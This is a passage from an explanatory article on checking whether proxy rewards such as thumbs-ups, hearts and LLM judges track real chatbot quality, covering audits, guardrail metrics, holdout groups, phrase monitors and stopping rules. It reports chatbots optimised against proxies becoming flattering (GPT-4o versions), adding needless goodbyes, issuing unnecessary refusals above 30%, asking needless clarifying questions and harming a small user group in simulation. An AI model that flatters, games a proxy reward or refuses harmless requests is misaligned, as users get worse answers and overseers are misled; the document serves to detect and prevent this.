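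As a compromise, Landesberg and Narayan suggest that the operator learn one correction, then test it on 50 to 200 expert grades from each new option. If the average error differs from zero, the operator learns a new correction for that option or stops reporting a quality score for it. In their experiment, a cheap judge scored five options' answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena requests. The correction worked for a larger model and for a changed prompt, but it overrated a deliberately unhelpful option by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the test detected.

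With the error size from the earlier example, 50 to 200 grades can reliably detect a bias of about 8 to 16 points. They would usually miss a bias of 3 points, such as one caused by the judge favoring a warm tone.

Using about 5% of the expensive grades, Landesberg and Narayan ordered 99% of the pairs of options correctly at a fourteenth of the cost. Averaged over all their settings, they ordered 94% correctly, compared with 91% for the uncorrected judge. The correction improved the confidence intervals much more. They contained the true value about 95% of the time with it and never without it. However, the "true" grades came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one but doesn't show that either agrees with experts.

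*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a more general correction that looks for groups of answers a judge consistently scores too high or too low, without needing a list of known biases. The correction raised judges' accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average. It still learns from errors that someone has graded, so it can't replace the audit.

### Testing a proxy on past experiments

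Audits also allow an operator to test the proxy itself. If the operator has stored the responses from earlier A/B tests, experts can grade samples of them now, and the operator can check whether the options that raised the proxy also raised quality. These are invented results from five such tests:

| Change tested | Change in thumbs-up rate | Change in audited quality |
|---|---|---|
| Web search added | +4% | +3 points |
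| Larger model | +6% | +4 points |
| Clearer layout | +3% | +1 point |
| Smaller model | −8% | −5 points |
| Warm closing line | +15% | −2 points |

The correlation between the two changes is 0.99 over the first four tests, but adding the closing line reduces it to 0.37. An operator that had tested only new models and features would trust thumbs-ups, let a bandit use them to choose among prompts, and end up with the closing line. The past experiments therefore need to include the kinds of change that the operator plans to optimise.

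Noise in the audit makes a good proxy look worse than it is. If true quality typically differs by 2 points between versions and each audited difference has a standard error of 2.5 points, even a perfect proxy would have a correlation of only about 0.62 with the audit. When the goal is another user signal, such as return visits, measuring both signals on the same users can make a proxy look better than it is. If one group happens to contain more cheerful people, it will have both more thumbs-ups and more returns. The operator can avoid this by measuring the two signals on different users within each group.

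### Meta's two tests of hearts

Han and colleagues' validation of hearts is one of the few that a company has published. Neither of their two tests compares hearts with answer quality.

Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their reward model's scores and the live rate of hearts, based on only ten chatbot versions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still a strong result. But they say none of these models had been directly optimised for hearts, so the test couldn't show what would happen after such optimisation.

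The later A/B test did reveal the problem, because helpfulness fell while both predicted and actual hearts rose. A company that checked only whether hearts rose as predicted would have been satisfied with the aggressive version. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to block releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction-following and safety.

The other test, which compared first-day reactions with whether users stayed, was only observational. A 10-point rise in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. If 30% of users normally stay, that would mean 31.6%.

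Even if the link between hearts and retention were causal, the effect would be tiny. The aggressive version raised hearts by only 0.028 percentage points. If the retention comparison also counted hearts per response, that increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. A better test would compare retention between the randomly assigned versions, though retention still measures only engagement.

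### The surrogate paradox

In medical research, a surrogate is a measurement that stands in for a later outcome. In a trial in the late 1980s, heart attack patients who took drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign, died at a higher rate than those who didn't. This is an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes but still makes outcomes worse.

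The same can happen with thumbs-ups. Suppose that with the current prompt, 80% of answers are correct, and users give a thumbs-up to 2% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. A new prompt adds a warm closing line, which doubles both rates, but the prompt also makes the model skip a check, so only 75% of answers are correct.

| | Current prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80% | 75% |
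| Thumbs-ups on correct answers | 2% | 4% |
| Thumbs-ups on wrong answers | 1% | 2% |
| Overall thumbs-up rate | 1.8% | 3.5% |

With either prompt, correct answers get twice as many thumbs-ups as wrong ones, so thumbs-ups indicate correctness among answers to the same prompt. But choosing the prompt with more thumbs-ups lowers accuracy. A correlation across individual answers therefore can't justify using a signal to choose between models or prompts. The operator needs evidence from experiments that varied the model or prompt.

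### Predicting long-term outcomes

Sometimes the operator cares about an outcome that takes months to observe, such as whether a customer renews. A *surrogate index* combines several early signals into one prediction of that outcome. The operator fits the prediction to old data in which the outcome is known, then applies it to both groups in a new A/B test and compares the average predictions.

Suppose old data show that each active day in a user's first week goes with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of still being a customer after 90 days, and each complaint with a 4-point lower chance. A new model raises the average number of active days per user from 2.0 to 2.2 and complaints from 0.10 to 0.15. An index combining the two predicts that 90-day retention will rise by 0.2 × 5 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.8 points, and the operator has this prediction after a week instead of three months.

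The prediction is right if the new model affects renewals only through the signals in the index and if those signals relate to renewal as they did before. Flattery could violate both conditions. It might bring people back in the first week but tire them by the second month, so that an extra active day no longer predicts renewal. Adding more signals helps only if one of them reflects the harm.

Landesberg and Narayan apply the surrogate index to model judges, but test its assumption instead of relying on it. The operator measures the true outcome for a small sample from each new option, which takes 90 days for a 90-day outcome. The operator can still use the index to choose provisionally, as long as they later compare the prediction with the actual outcome and are prepared to reverse the decision.

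### Guardrail metrics

A *guardrail metric* is a measure that must not get worse, whatever the proxy reward does. In a weighted sum of hearts and helpfulness, a large enough gain in hearts can compensate for any loss of helpfulness. A guardrail prevents this trade by turning helpfulness into a condition:

$$\text{maximise the proxy, subject to } \; Q_{\text{new}} \geq Q_{\text{old}} - \delta$$

where *Q* is the guarded measure and *δ* is the largest drop the operator will accept. If Meta's helpfulness scores are on the usual scale, annotators would prefer the baseline to the moderate version about 52% of the time and to the aggressive one about 56%, so a limit of 53% would have blocked only the aggressive version.

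The operator should require the whole confidence interval to lie above the limit, rather than just check that the test found no significant drop, because a small test rarely finds one. If 80% of answers are good with both options, showing with 80% power that the new one is less than 5 points worse takes about 800 grades per option. A limit of 2 points takes almost 5,000. Guardrails also block some harmless releases. With ten independent guardrails, each with a 5% false alarm rate, an option that is no worse on any of them has a 40% chance of failing at least one.

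An operator can easily test for sycophancy before any user is involved. Cheng and colleagues used forum posts whose writers had been judged by other readers to be in the wrong, and these posts could serve as the test. The models they studied sided with the writer 51% of the time on average, and about 1,600 posts per model would be enough to detect a rise to 56%. The operator would have to replace the posts regularly and keep them out of training, or the model could learn the right answer to this kind of post and still flatter people elsewhere.

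A guardrail works only if it can stop a release. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception before the GPT-4o update, but it mostly used them to track progress. It has since promised to let such problems block a launch. It also plans to let volunteers try some versions early. This may reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, although the volunteers may like the chatbot more than most users do.

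### A randomly routed slice of traffic

A router changes which requests each option receives, so its log soon stops being a fair comparison. The operator can prevent this by sending a small share of requests, such as 2%, to an option picked at random, so that each option keeps receiving both easy and hard questions. Sridhar and colleagues' regret proof similarly requires every option to have at least a small fixed chance of selection on every request. They ensure this by mixing some uniform random choice into the router's decisions.

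The slice also allows *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how a new routing rule would have done without deploying it. The operator keeps the requests where the random choice matches the new rule's choice, and applies inverse propensity weighting to their rewards. With four options and 100,000 requests in the slice, about 25,000 match any given rule, and each counts four times. The operator can test many rules on the same data, though the rule that scores best will look better than it is.

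If the share of satisfied users is 8 percentage points higher with the router than with random choices, choosing at random for 2% of traffic lowers overall satisfaction by 0.16 points. The harm is much greater for people who get a weak model on a medical question, so an operator may want to exclude such topics from random selection and accept that it can't evaluate new routing rules for them.

Off-policy evaluation works for choosing among existing options, but usually not for a new model, because the log contains none of its answers. In principle, one could give more weight to logged answers that the new model would be likely to write. Landesberg and Narayan tried this and ordered only 38% of pairs correctly, or 47% after stabilising the weights, compared with 50% for guessing. Few logged answers resembled what the new models would typically write. Generating and grading new answers worked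 far better.

Any flaws in the reward also affect the method's results. If the reward is a thumbs-up, the method will accurately identify the rule that earns the most thumbs-ups, even if another rule gives better answers. Drawing part of the audit sample from the random slice solves this, because an expert's grade can then be used as the reward.

### Holdout groups

Most A/B tests end after a week or two, and the winner becomes the baseline for the next test. A *holdout group* is a random set of users who stay on an old version for months while everyone else receives the updates. Comparing the two groups shows the combined effect of the updates, including effects that appear slowly, such as users getting tired of a chatty style.

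Nie and colleagues report strong growth in engagement with Meta's characters over nine months, but they say that it wasn't entirely due to the new models. Each version had its own seven-day test, and those tests can't show whether the gains lasted or added up. A holdout group could have separated the models' contribution from that of, for example, advertising or new features.

If a service has a million users and 40% are active each month, a 1% holdout can detect a lasting difference of about 1.4 percentage points in that share with 80% power. The operator should compare everyone originally assigned, including people who have since left. Otherwise, a version that drove away its unhappiest users would look good.

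Users in the holdout miss months of improvements, and the operator has to keep an old model running. The operator must also give these users urgent safety fixes, which makes the comparison less clean. A holdout is too slow to stop a bad release, and it measures only what users do unless experts grade answers from both groups.

### Monitoring length, phrases and refusals

Simple counts can reveal changes in style within minutes. Nie and colleagues track features such as length, lists, emojis, particular phrases and unnecessary refusals after each stage of training. They also compare how often each feature occurs in responses that annotators or reward models preferred and in those they rejected. If preferred responses contain far more emojis, training will probably add emojis, so the team can act beforehand.

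This kind of monitoring found that the phrases "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown" each appeared in 3% to 4% of responses. Cleaning the training data cut repetitive phrases by 60%. Unnecessary refusals rose above 30% on Meta's internal tests in versions 5 and 6 and later fell to about 20%.

Detecting a change in what a chatbot says takes much less data than detecting a change in user feedback. About 1,300 responses from each version are enough to detect that Meta's moderate chatbot said "bye" more often than the baseline, compared with about a million to detect the change in hearts. Since nobody would have known to look for "bye", a program could compare the frequencies of 10,000 words and phrases. After correcting for that many tests, it would need about 4,800 responses from each version.

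Counts of features such as length and refusals can show that a model's answers changed, but not whether the change was bad. Longer answers may be more complete, and a drop in refusals may mean that the model is less safe or only that it has stopped refusing harmless requests. A length monitor would not have flagged Meta's heart experiment, where length changed by at most 2%. Counts would also miss flattery that is worded differently each time, and they would not distinguish an answer of $3,360 from one of $1,793.

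### When to stop

A stopping rule states in advance which result will end the optimisation. Without one, people tend to explain away a bad sign after weeks of work on a version, especially when users seem to like it. Meta's rule for its characters is a predicted win rate of at most 65%, which adds almost no work because the team computes win rates anyway. It calculates them with two kinds of preference model, one that scores each response separately and one that compares two responses, so that a version can't pass by exploiting only one. But the rule measures how far Meta has optimised against the proxy, not how quality changed.

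An operator with an audit sample can measure quality directly and stop when the proxy keeps rising but the experts' grades don't. Because of noise, the measured grade will fall in about half of all rounds even if quality is unchanged, so a rule that stops at any fall would give a false alarm that often. Requiring two falls in a row reduces false alarms to a quarter but lets a harmful trend continue for another round.

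Daily checks on an A/B test cause a similar problem. If an operator looks at the results ten times and stops at the first significant difference, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 19%. That may be acceptable when deciding whether to withdraw a possibly harmful version, but it is too high for declaring a winner. To declare a winner, the operator should use a stricter threshold or wait until the planned end of the test.

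### Matching checks to known failures

Nobody has rerun the failed releases with these checks in place, so the following table is a judgement about which checks would probably have worked. It includes Williams and colleagues' simulation as a case of harm to a small group, which random audits are least likely to catch.

| Failure | Check most likely to catch it | How early | Why it could still miss |
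|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, version GG: flattery | Blind audit that includes users who are in the wrong | Before release | The previous version may have been almost as flattering |
| GPT-4o, version HH: more extreme flattery | Sycophancy guardrail that can block a release | Before the A/B test | The limit may be too loose |
| Meta's chatbot: needless goodbyes | Phrase monitor | Before the A/B test, with a few thousand responses | The more cheerful tone has no fixed wording |
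| Meta's characters, version 12: less engagement | Stopping rule based on the gap between win rates | Before the A/B test | Meta had no earlier failure from which to set a limit |
| Composer: broken tool calls | Count of invalid calls | Within a few five-hour training cycles | A slow rise looks like normal variation |
| Composer: needless clarifying questions | Count of edits per request, with an audit of the questions | Within days | The count alone can't tell useful questions from needless ones |
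| Simulated chatbot: harm to 2% of users | Separate audit samples for different groups of users | Before the next round of training | The operator may not know which groups to separate |
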